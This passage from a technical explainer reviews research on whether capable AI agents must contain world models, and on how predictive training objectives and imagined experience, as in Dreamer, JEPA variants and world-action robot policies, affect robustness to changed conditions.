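The courier's first turn shows which bet it has chosen. "More than *k*" is almost certain to win at *k* = 0 and can't win at *k* = 25. A perfect agent switches to "at most *k*" at *k* = 7, because the chance of seven or fewer openings is 51%. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an estimate of 28%, close to the true 30%. An agent with δ = 0.1 might switch at *k* = 8, which gives 32%. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the observer a complete world model from the agent's choices alone.

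Each push counts as two sub-goals (getting to the gate and pushing it, then getting the required outcome) and the first turn counts as one, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. The theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate of *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ = 0.1, this gives:

| True probability *P* | Depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.105 |
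| 0.5 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 0.010 |

Longer goals require more accurate knowledge, and their length can offset poor reliability in the bound. An agent with δ = 0.9 is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it achieves that on goals of depth 451, the bound for *P* = 0.5 is again 0.105.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an outcome that follows 1% of pushes, the possible error at depth 51 is twice the probability. Even a better proof couldn't rule out an agent that thinks the outcome impossible. A 1% event most likely never happens in 25 pushes, so such an agent places the same bets as one that knows the true figure. The same holds for any probability below about 2.7%. To guarantee an estimate within a fifth of the true 1%, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 5,500. An agent can therefore be competent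 at a very wide range of tasks and still know nothing about a rare hazard, and a change in conditions could easily make that hazard common.

Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. To get through a gate on the next push, the courier needs to know only which gate is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent reveals nothing about the value of any single transition probability. The agent in the 2024 paper also makes one decision, but it must adjust that decision to known changes in the odds, which takes more than a ranking.

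Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction method works, but it doesn't show that model-free agents acquire world models in practice, because these agents already planned with a learned world model.

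### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that sees everything, never acts at random and does well on every goal. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 pushes, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to 0.19.

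Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. Suppose again that the gate opens on 30% of pushes, and the courier can aim either for one opening or for several failures in a row. Three failures in a row have a 34% chance, so a perfect agent prefers them to one opening. Four have only a 24% chance, so it prefers the opening. These two choices alone are enough to infer that the gate's chance of opening is between 28% and 32%. By contrast, a goal such as "at most 7 openings in 25 pushes" is a vast list of alternatives, because it covers every order in which those successes and failures could occur.

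Cifuentes's theorem extends the result to hidden states. Even if every place in town looks identical to the courier, a sufficiently capable courier must still know how often the gate opens. This holds because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit. The courier's only intelligent act is its opening bet. After that, it can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the gate 25 times, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness could also invalidate the result.

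This example shows a weakness in how people use these theorems. An agent that bets correctly on how often every gate opens must know how often gates open, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. The proofs are still informative, because they need only a small family of such bets and show how the required accuracy depends on depth and failure rate. But it's unclear how many useful agents would bet this accurately. A household robot could clear every table its owner sets without distinguishing a glass that slips in 1% of grasps from one that slips in 2%.

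*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence explicit and concludes that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that different tests require different knowledge. Its theorems assume only low average regret over a set of bets, and they allow the agent to choose randomly. If one side of a bet wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, an agent that picks the less likely side with probability *w* loses 0.4*w* of a possible 0.7, so its regret, as a share of the best result, is about 57% of *w*. An agent with 5% regret therefore picks the less likely side about 9% of the time. On a nearly even bet, picking the less likely side adds almost no regret, so good performance is weak evidence of what the agent knows.

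The result about memory is probably the most relevant to brittleness. Suppose the courier stands at the same corner on two occasions and its camera shows the same picture, but on only one of them has it already found a barrier further along. The best route differs between the two occasions, so an agent that doesn't store the difference must do badly on at least one. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low regret can't have a memory that merges histories requiring opposite, confident bets. A robot that copes with hidden changes must therefore retain evidence of them, which a policy that reacts only to the current image can't do.

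An observer can't recover everything from an agent's bets. When states are hidden, an either-or bet shows only whether an outcome's probability is above or below 50%. To find the probability itself, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds. An agent's choices also don't generally reveal counterfactuals, such as whether the robot would have arrived on time on this particular trip if it had taken the other route. Nayebi also mentions 2026 extensions by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, which recover models in fully observed environments.

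*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines which transitions an agent must know for a given set of goals, instead of demanding a model that is accurate everywhere. A single poorly understood transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if the agent seldom meets it. Conversely, a long task on a website may depend on one critical step, such as logging in. Identifying the transitions that matter therefore seems a better aim for making systems less brittle. The courier, for example, needs to know a lot about the one bridge that every route crosses, but almost nothing about a cul-de-sac with no customers.

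### From "necessary" to "worth adding"

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this is a reason to build explicitly model-based ones. The theorem supports the first claim only if "model-free" means having no predictive knowledge. An agent that is model-free in the usual sense can satisfy the theorem with an implicit world model. The theorem doesn't settle the engineering question of whether to add an explicit one. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, which the agent may not use to plan.

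*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) similarly cites the 2025 theorem as establishing that general agents need world models, calls world modelling a crucial missing piece, and builds a world model for agents that work through text. The theorem implies that today's agents already have a world model if they are general in its sense. If they aren't, it doesn't show that a separately trained one would make them general. The case for building one has to come from experiments, which the paper also reports.

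The courier that planned with an outdated map had a world model and still failed, so having a world model is not enough for robustness. This is consistent with the 2024 proof that a good causal model is sufficient, because that proof requires the agent to know what has changed, and the courier didn't. Separate results bound how much a planner loses when its model is wrong.

The two DeepMind papers also concern different kinds of change. The 2025 theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change, so it applies to a new address but not to a closed street. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. To plan for new goals, the courier can rely on statistics about how today's combination of rain and flooding leads to tomorrow's. It doesn't need to know which causes which on a given day until the city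 installs pumps in the underpass. A world model that has only learned to predict the next state could therefore work well for new goals but mislead the agent after a change in physics or layout.

The theorems give reason to doubt that there are shortcuts to building a general agent. If general competence requires an accurate world model, building such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, no agent can guarantee good results on long tasks, and Richens and colleagues conclude that agents will have to learn some things while carrying out the task.

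The 2024 theorem also implies that a policy must do badly after at least one intervention if its decisions don't encode how some relevant part of the world works. But the theorem doesn't show whether that intervention will ever occur in practice. The robot policy that Fei and colleagues trained on more varied data learned to cope with a moved camera without a separate world model, and its users might never need it to handle every other possible change.

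## Learning to predict as a source of sturdier features

The theorems show that robust agents need predictive knowledge, but not how they should acquire it. One cheap method is to make prediction an extra exercise during training. The policy's network learns both to choose actions and to predict what the camera will show later, by minimising a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(action) + λ*L*(future)

The first term measures action error, the second measures prediction error, and λ sets the weight of the second. Both tasks use the same encoder, so both influence what it represents. After training, engineers can delete the predictor, and the policy runs without planning or simulating anything.

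An encoder trained with the action loss alone can rely on a shortcut, such as the colour of the shop on a corner where the courier always turned left. Predicting the view a second later requires more information, such as where the kerb is and how fast the van is moving. These things also determine whether an action will work, and they still matter after someone repaints the shop. Prediction also gives the network much more feedback, because an action consists of a few numbers and an image consists of thousands.

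Most of an image may be irrelevant to the task, so an encoder can get good at predicting details that don't matter.

### Pixels, latent states and distractions

If the network has to predict pixels, each part of the image counts in proportion to its area. In a 64-by-64 image, a 4-by-4-pixel ball covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. An encoder that ignores the ball but gets the wallpaper right will have low error. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) warned that irrelevant content could use up the capacity of the latent state and obscure the useful part of the training signal.

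*Segment to Focus* (2026) shows this. Its test scenes had a video playing behind a simulated robot, and a model trained to reconstruct whole images reproduced the video as accurately as it did the robot. When the loss covered only the robot and the surfaces it touched, the model still reproduced those sharply but blurred the background.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner test in *StarWM*. The agent's actions change the colour, shape and size of an object. At every step, the object jumps to a random position in front of a random video, so its current position is useless for predicting the next step. DreamerV3, an agent that learns its world model partly by reconstructing images, stored the position almost perfectly, but over 15 predicted steps it lost track of the shape, which was predictable.

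The main alternative is to predict latent states, as a JEPA does. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) removes the image decoder and trains the latent state to carry information about features of future observations. In small experiments, this method matched Dreamer on plain scenes and did substantially better on scenes with distractors or natural video.

Latent objectives also have weaknesses. A contrastive loss trains the encoder to give neighbouring frames similar codes and unrelated frames different ones. Encoding a background video that plays in order can satisfy this loss about as well as encoding the robot. StarWM combines a contrastive loss with inverse dynamics, in which the network predicts the action from the frames before and after it. Inverse dynamics encourages the network to represent whatever the agent controls, but not a stationary target or a ball that moves passively.

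Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues tested both cases (higher scores are better):

| Task | Background video | Default StarWM | With reward prediction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed target | Frames in random order | 690 | 657 |
| Reach a fixed target | Frames in order | 391 | 789 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | Frames in random order | 98 | 303 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | Frames in order | 114 | 304 |

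A network can't distinguish a goal from a distraction using observations alone if both are predictable and outside its control. The reward supplies the missing information. Researchers have used the reward this way since at least 2021, when a method called TIA trained two world models side by side and kept reward information out of one so that it would absorb the irrelevant content. *TaskSense* (2026), which describes TIA, instead filters the image before it reaches the encoder.

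The agents in these StarWM experiments trained with the distracting videos present. The results therefore show that some objectives help agents learn better amid distractions, which is a little different from helping them cope with distractions that first appear after training.

### New levels of familiar games

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had not seen.

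The study centred on MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and its own future actions, but never what the screen will look like. Anand and colleagues built a model-free version of the agent by replacing planning with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly. They also added prediction tasks to MuZero. Scores run from 0 to 1, the best possible:

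| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero + reconstructing images | 0.57 |
| MuZero + contrastive prediction | 0.63 |
| MuZero + predicting its own latent states | 0.64 |

The second row is the best evidence here that learning to predict improves features. That agent learned a model but didn't plan with it, and it still closed 0.09 of the 0.14 gap between Q-learning and MuZero. The gains in the last three rows are harder to attribute, because MuZero may have planned better as well as used better features. Latent prediction beat image reconstruction, which fits the argument that reconstruction wastes capacity.

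Reconstruction still helped, which is surprising if a model needs to represent only what affects the reward. Anand and colleagues decoded MuZero's latent states in a chase game and found that plain MuZero encoded its character's position precisely at the current step, but not in its predictions a few steps ahead. With image reconstruction added, the predictions tracked the character. In complicated games, the reward alone may provide too little information for a model to learn even the parts of the world that affect the reward.

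The benefit depended on varied training data. With only 10 training levels, the extra prediction tasks barely improved scores on new levels, but with 100 or more they helped a lot. The extra prediction tasks also didn't help with new goals in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded on 26.5% of attempts at unseen ones without image reconstruction and 25.0% with it, compared with 6.8% for Q-learning. Anand and colleagues suggest that data from the training tasks may not have been enough to learn a model that works for other tasks, and that the agent still had to discover the new reward.

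### When latent prediction recovers the true variables

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, latent prediction leads the encoder to the variables that govern the world, such as the angles of a robot's joints. This guarantee makes latent prediction more dependable when those conditions hold. LeJEPA is a version of JEPA that avoids the constant code by forcing its codes to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

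Suppose the world has *N* hidden variables, written together as *z*. The encoder sees only images, which depend on *z* in some complicated and unknown way. In the theorem, the variables are independent and Gaussian, and each drifts from one view to the next:

*z′* = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The encoder turns an image into a code *h*(*z*), and training minimises the average squared distance between *h*(*z′*) and *h*(*z*). Klindt and colleagues prove that the smallest possible average is 2(1 − ρ)*N*, and that an encoder reaches it only if *h*(*z*) = *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. Such an encoder recovers the true variables up to that rotation or reflection.

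The proof works because nonlinear features are harder to predict than linear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a code proportional to a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring views. A purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one has a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Any nonlinear component therefore lowers the code's correlation between views, so the best code is linear.

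A code that is a rotation of the true variables would help robustness. If a code mixes an object's position with its colour, a policy that reads the position will go wrong when the colour changes, whereas a simple linear readout can separate the two in a rotated code. Rotation also preserves distances, so a planner that minimises its distance to a goal will choose the same actions as one that knows the true variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives conditions for a stronger result, in which a JEPA that takes actions into account recovers each causal variable separately.

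Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee. Many real variables aren't Gaussian (a door is usually open or shut), but they argue that the quantities that matter for a task often combine many small influences, which tends to produce a bell curve. They also prove that small departures from the ideal training result cause only small errors.

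They tested the theory on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear readout of the code explained 95% of the variance in the angles. They then trained encoders on 10,000 episodes from a policy trained to reach targets. A linear readout of the best encoder's code explained about 80% of the variance for one joint and 78% for the other. Linear predictions of the code from the true angles never explained more than half of the code's variance, so much of what the encoder had learned was not a linear function of the angles.

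Goal-directed behaviour violated several assumptions at once. The wrist spent much of its time near two extreme positions, the joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder sometimes went past a half-turn, at which point different angles look the same. The experiment doesn't show which of these made the results worse. The test images were Gaussian samples for both groups of encoders, so the second group was also tested on a different mix of arm positions from the one it had trained on. When paired frames were one frame apart, almost nothing changed between them, and the encoder recovered almost nothing about the wrist. A gap of eight frames worked best.

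LeJEPA in this form only pulls neighbouring codes together. It has no separate predictor and ignores actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to a world in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise. The extended theorem also requires the actions to vary even when the state doesn't.

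Suppose a driver always brakes in proportion to speed, so that the car loses 20% of its speed every second. A model in which the brakes cause this and a model in which cars slow down by themselves and brakes do nothing both fit the recordings perfectly. If the driver's braking varies slightly at random, the recordings provide only weak evidence about which model is right. With random variation of size σ, a model's squared error on untried actions can be 1/σ² times its squared error on the recorded ones, or 100 times for σ = 0.1.

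The imitator with the brake light had the same problem. It matters most for a planner, which has to compare actions that nobody demonstrated, but it also limits which features a model can learn from prediction. Klindt and colleagues recommend pretraining on exploratory data that resembles a random walk. Robot demonstrations are nearly the opposite, because experts move purposefully and do much the same thing each time.

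### Separating the ingredients in robot policies

World-action models usually differ from ordinary robot policies in several ways at once, so a higher success rate doesn't show that learning to predict was the cause. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices: the pretrained weights the policy starts from, the training loss on future observations, and the components the policy keeps when it runs.

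They call their policies Just Action Models. During training, a small extra network reads the policy's features of the current camera image and predicts a code for a later image, up to 32 steps ahead. A second, frozen network computes the correct code from the recording. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and correct codes. Both networks are discarded after training. The policy never generates an image, even during training.

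Yu and colleagues applied this to two WAMs: FastWAM, which starts from a video generator, and ImageWAM, which starts from an image editor. Both normally learn to generate future images in training but skip this step when they run. For each one, Yu and colleagues kept the architecture, robot data and training budget fixed and changed only the loss. The table gives success rates in percent on altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus:

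| Training loss | FastWAM | ImageWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45.55 | 61.35 |
| Actions + generating future images | 55.31 | 65.27 |
| Actions + code of the current image | 44.62 | 69.65 |
| Actions + code of future images | 55.58 | 79.95 |
| Actions + future code from a random network | 58.63 | 72.51 |
| Actions + future code from an image compressor | 64.54 | 76.43 |

In rows three and four, the frozen network is a pretrained copy of the policy's own backbone, the large network that processes its images.

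With the best target for each policy, learning to predict raised both policies' scores on altered tasks by about 19 points, even though neither policy predicts anything when it runs. The gains were much smaller on the original LIBERO tasks, where FastWAM rose from 95.25% to 98.15% and ImageWAM from 90.20% to 96.75%. Since each policy scored fairly similarly on the original tasks with and without this training, most of the gain on altered tasks looks like real robustness.

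Both policies did better with future targets than with current ones, by 11 and 10 points. But ImageWAM did 8 points better when it predicted a code of the current image than when it trained on the action loss alone, so part of its gain came from having a second visual task of any kind.

FastWAM did best when it predicted codes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images so that it can rebuild them in detail. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that abstract targets work better than pixels. FastWAM's usual video-generation loss uses codes from the same VAE, so the 9-point improvement can't come from a more abstract target. The new loss may help because all the information for the prediction has to come from the features of the current image, whereas a video generator learns by cleaning up a noisy version of the future and so already sees part of the answer. Even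 a frozen network with random weights provided a useful target. Its codes contain no learned knowledge, but they still change consistently when the scene changes.

The starting weights mattered a great deal. When FastWAM's backbone started from random weights, its success on the original tasks fell from over 97% to 84% with a random target and 71% with a pretrained one. A policy built on Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model, scored 77.03% on the altered tasks with the action loss alone. Learning to predict added only 4 points, bringing it to 81.14%, slightly above the best ImageWAM result. A policy built on DINOv2-L, an image encoder trained without labels, rose from 68.26% to 70.39%. These gains are closer to the roughly 2 points that another team got by adding a world-modelling objective to a VLA. Video generation is therefore not necessary for robust features, and prediction may add much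 less when the backbone is already strong.

The effects on particular changes are inconsistent. Success rates in percent, before and after Yu and colleagues brought in their prediction loss:

| Policy and comparison | Camera moved | New starting pose | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM: generation → prediction | 24.2 → 25.4 | 50.3 → 68.0 | 49.5 → 46.2 |
| ImageWAM: generation → prediction | 57.9 → 83.8 | 54.8 → 49.2 | 66.7 → 80.1 |
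| Qwen3.5-2B: actions only → prediction | 80.0 → 80.8 | 68.0 → 61.4 | 54.8 → 81.7 |
| DINOv2-L: actions only → prediction | 37.9 → 55.4 | 33.0 → 39.1 | 85.5 → 77.4 |

The last column does not rise in every row, which suggests that prediction does not reliably teach an encoder to ignore backgrounds. The gains seem to depend on each policy's weaknesses and on which target it learned to predict.

There are other reasons for caution. The tests used 1,506 of the benchmark's roughly 10,000 altered tasks, with one attempt at each, all in simulation. Repeated training runs of the two best policies differed by less than a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. But the choice of target mattered a lot, and Yu and colleagues report the best one for each policy. FastWAM did no better with a pretrained copy of its own backbone as the target than with video generation. The weight λ also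 needed tuning. Only one of the four values they tried with that target beat video generation on the original tasks. FastWAM's current-image target may also have contained some information about the future, which makes that comparison less clear. The policies with different backbones also differ in architecture and in how they produce actions, so ranking them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

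On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the new loss made almost no difference. In randomised scenes, FastWAM succeeded in 91.20% of trials with video generation and 91.18% with prediction. Those scores left less room for improvement.

### Prediction as a regulariser

In *Robust-WAM*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) keep video generation and add a semantic target. They argue that VAE codes make a policy sensitive to lighting and texture because a VAE has to preserve both. They add extra inputs to the part of the network that produces actions, and train these inputs to match the features that DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, extracts from future frames. These features describe the content of a scene and are less sensitive to its lighting.

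This raised FastWAM's success on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark from 49.7% to 58.9%. When the target was features of the current frame instead, success rose only to 52.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from predicting future features. A stronger WAM, GE-Act, improved less, from 78.0% to 80.9%.

The method also worked on a real robot arm. Yan and colleagues trained policies on three tasks under white light, then tested them under purple and cyan light. GE-Act's success rate fell from 80.0% to 57.3%, but with the added loss it fell only from 82.7% to 80.0%. The effect is large over 150 trials in coloured light, although lighting is exactly the kind of change that DINOv3 features should help with.

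Semantic targets aren't sufficient on their own. LDA-1B, a WAM that predicts semantic codes but lacks large-scale video pretraining, reached 45.5% on LIBERO-Plus. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that such targets should supplement a pretrained video model rather than replace it. But LDA-1B differs from the other policies in too many ways for its score to settle the point. Yu and colleagues also got their best FastWAM result with VAE codes, which Yan and colleagues blame for brittleness. The two studies agree more clearly that predicting the future works better than describing the present.

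*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Its policy and world model share an encoder that reads 3D point clouds, and both are trained with the combined loss at λ = 1. When objects moved unexpectedly in Meta-World, the policy succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a version without imagination. On a real robot, the figures were 83.3% and 3.3%.

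Better features probably explain little of this. When something moves, the robot switches from its ordinary visual input to the world model's predictions and uses a separate pose estimator to correct for the object's new position. In one stress test, it ignored all observations after the start of the task and still succeeded in 76.7% of real trials.

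## Training a policy on imagined experience

In most of the robot studies so far, learning to predict changed what a policy's encoder represents, but the policy still learned its actions from recordings. A world model can also generate experience for the policy to learn from, as in Sutton's Dyna and Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment. Practising this way could prepare a policy for conditions it has rarely or never met.

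### How Dreamer works

The best-known modern algorithm of this kind is Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3. It trains a world model, a critic that estimates the value of each state, and an actor, which is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor plays in the real environment, and the agent stores the results.
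2. The world model trains on the stored experience.
3. Starting from stored moments, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results for 16 steps, without producing any images.
4. The critic and the actor learn from these imagined steps.

The world model's state has two parts. A memory *h* summarises the past, and a code *z* describes the current observation *x*. The encoder *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*) produces the code from the observation, while the predictor *p*(*z* | *h*) has to guess it from memory alone. In imagination there is no observation, so the predictor's guess takes the place of the encoder's code. Training minimises

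*L* = *L*(prediction) + *L*(dynamics) + 0.1 *L*(representation)

The prediction term measures how well the state accounts for the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. The other two terms measure the gap between *q* and *p*. The dynamics term adjusts the predictor to match the encoder, and the representation term adjusts the encoder to produce more predictable codes. The representation term has a low weight because too much pressure towards predictability would make the encoder discard information. Both terms stop having any effect once the gap is small, which helps prevent the constant code described earlier.

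The agent then works backwards through each imagined rollout to calculate a return for every step:

*R* = *r* + γ*c*[(1 − λ)*v′* + λ*R′*]

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *c* is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, *v′* is the critic's estimate for the next state, and *R′* is the return calculated for the next step. A higher λ puts more weight on the rollout and less on the critic. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value. The rollout covers only 16 steps, so the critic estimates the return from all later steps.

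The critic learns to predict *R*. The actor learns to maximise the average of

[(*R* − *v*) / max(1, *S*)] × log π(*a* | *s*) + a small bonus for randomness

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of the chosen action and *S* is the typical spread of returns. If the critic expects 0.5 at a junction and an imagined left turn returns 0.8, turning left becomes more likely.

When it acts, DreamerV3 takes an action from the actor without looking ahead. Anything it gained from imagination must already be in the policy.

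### Many tasks, one set of settings

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Collecting a diamond requires finding 12 items in order, in a world that is randomly generated each time. All ten training runs succeeded within 100 million steps.

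Hafner and colleagues call the algorithm robust because nobody has to retune it for each task. This differs from an agent's ability to cope when its own task changes. They trained agents separately for each benchmark and tested them under the same kind of conditions. Even on Procgen, which can test agents on unseen levels, they used the unlimited set of levels and held none out for testing.

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* shows that a policy trained on imagined experience can fail when the task changes. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) trained DreamerV3 to balance a pole on a cart, using images of a pole of one fixed length. It scored 0.06 on much shorter and longer poles, on a scale where 0 is the score for random actions and 1 is the score for an agent trained on the test length.

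The successor, Dreamer 4, learns from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes three phases of training. A large video model first learns to predict *Minecraft* play. The model then learns to predict rewards and to imitate the recorded players' actions. Finally, the policy improves through imagined play, with a penalty for moving too far from the behavior it learned by imitation. Obtaining diamonds in *Minecraft* takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without interacting with the game during training. It used 100 times less data than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings.

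To address causal confusion, Dreamer 4 gives the network the current task as an input but hides it from the part that predicts the future. Otherwise, the model might learn that trees fall whenever the task is to collect wood, whatever the player does, and a policy trained in that model would be rewarded even if it did nothing.

Imagined practice contributed to Dreamer 4's success, because the full agent did better than a version that used the same world model but only imitated the recordings. DreamerV3's success is harder to attribute. When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of its training signal, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, so better features may explain much of its success.

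### Why imagined practice might beat stored experience

An agent can also learn by replaying stored experience, which never contains a false prediction. A learned model can generate new experience, but a value function can also generalise to situations it hasn't seen, so it isn't obvious why a model should help. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) give an answer in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* for deterministic worlds where the agent knows the reward function.

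Suppose the agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each with its own correct value function. It could discard every world that contradicts its data and keep the value functions of the rest. Or it could discard every value function that fails a consistency check on the stored steps:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

This check uses the Bellman equation, which requires the value of an action to equal its reward plus the value of the best next action. Q-learning on stored experience approximates this check. Young and colleagues prove that discarding worlds never leaves more candidates than checking values does, and sometimes leaves fewer.

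Their example amounts to two lamps and a countdown. The agent has two moves, and on each it can press A, press B or wait. It gets a reward if both lamps are on when the countdown reaches zero. The data contain only first moves:

| Lamps before the move | Press A | Press B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Only A on | Only B on | Both off |
| Both on | Only B on | Only A on | Both on |

Suppose the agent knows that neither lamp affects the other and that the buttons work the same way on every move. The table then shows that each button switches its own lamp. The agent can therefore earn the reward from a start with both lamps off by pressing A and then B. The recordings don't include this sequence, or even its second move, pressing B when only lamp A is on. The model predicts the result of that move by combining two facts from different recordings: pressing B turns lamp B on if it was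 off, and pressing B leaves lamp A on if it was on.

An agent that only replays these six moves could conclude that every action is worthless until the countdown reaches zero. None of the recorded moves earned a reward, so a value of zero before and after each move passes the check. That conclusion would be right if both lamps always went out. The data rule that out, but the check compares only values, so it doesn't detect the contradiction.

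The advantage depends on knowing that the lamps work separately. If any state could lead to any other, regardless of what happened elsewhere, the data would give no information about untried moves. Young and colleagues prove that discarding worlds gives no advantage in that case.

They also tested whether an ordinary neural network could discover this kind of structure. Their agents learned from fixed data to reach the goal in 3-by-3 mazes. The data covered every move in mazes with one wall and varying amounts of the two-wall mazes used for testing. One agent replayed the data, while the others practised on model rollouts of 1 or 10 steps that started from recorded positions. An agent failed if most of its 30 training runs chose the wrong move in any square.

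| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | 1-step rollouts | 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves from the farthest square only | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The network had learned from the one-wall mazes that walls block movement. With one-step rollouts, the agent could learn what happens when it leaves the recorded path. With ten-step rollouts, it could explore the whole maze from the farthest square. But without data from the test mazes, it had no states from which to start a rollout.

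In three larger tasks, each update used either 320 stored steps or 32 imagined rollouts of 10 steps. The comparison is well matched because both agents used the same learning algorithm and number of updates. In random mazes and a button-pressing game, the best learned models beat replay by a clear margin once the tasks were complicated enough. In an open grid with no structure to exploit, a learned model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

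In the third task, the agent had to activate the ends of several pipes at the same moment, and earned nothing for activating only some. Surprisingly, in harder versions, policies trained in some learned models did better than policies trained in an exact copy of the rules. Those models wrongly predicted a partial reward for near misses, which probably guided the agent towards the full solution. Imagined practice can therefore help for reasons unrelated to accurate prediction.

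### Practising for a change in physics

Ordinary rollouts don't prepare an agent for a change in physics if the model has learned only one set of physical rules. Engineers can add variation by altering the model's predictions. *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (Ball, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does this with simple transformations that imitate changes in a robot's physical properties. For example, shrinking every predicted movement could imitate a heavier robot. The policy receives a description of the transformation in use, so it can learn a different response to each.

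In a new environment, the agent estimates which transformation best matches what it observes. Ball and colleagues tested this under more than 100 changes in dynamics. Such changes could reduce the performance of existing methods by up to 90%. Their policies often succeeded where a strong baseline failed, although all the original data came from a single environment.

Prasanna and colleagues instead varied the training environments and tested whether it helps to tell the agent what has changed. This corresponds to the assumption in Richens and Everitt's theorem that the agent knows which intervention has occurred. They compared four versions of DreamerV3 on the pole task and on a simulated walking robot with stronger or weaker motors. All four learned from images:

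| Version of Dreamer | Pole length, training range | Pole length, outside it | Motor strength, training range | Motor strength, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one setting | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Trained on 100 settings, not told the value | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Value added to the observation | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Value given to the world model and policy | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

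The "training range" is the range covered by the 100 settings, and much of it was therefore new to the agent in the first row. Training on varied settings and knowing the value both helped, but even the best version was far from expert level on unfamiliar pole lengths. An agent can know a pole's exact length and still have a poor model of how a pole of that length behaves.

Telling the agent the gravity and motor strength didn't always help either. When both were outside the training range and the walking robot received measurements instead of images, the version that wasn't told scored 0.76, while the version with the values built into its model scored 0.68.

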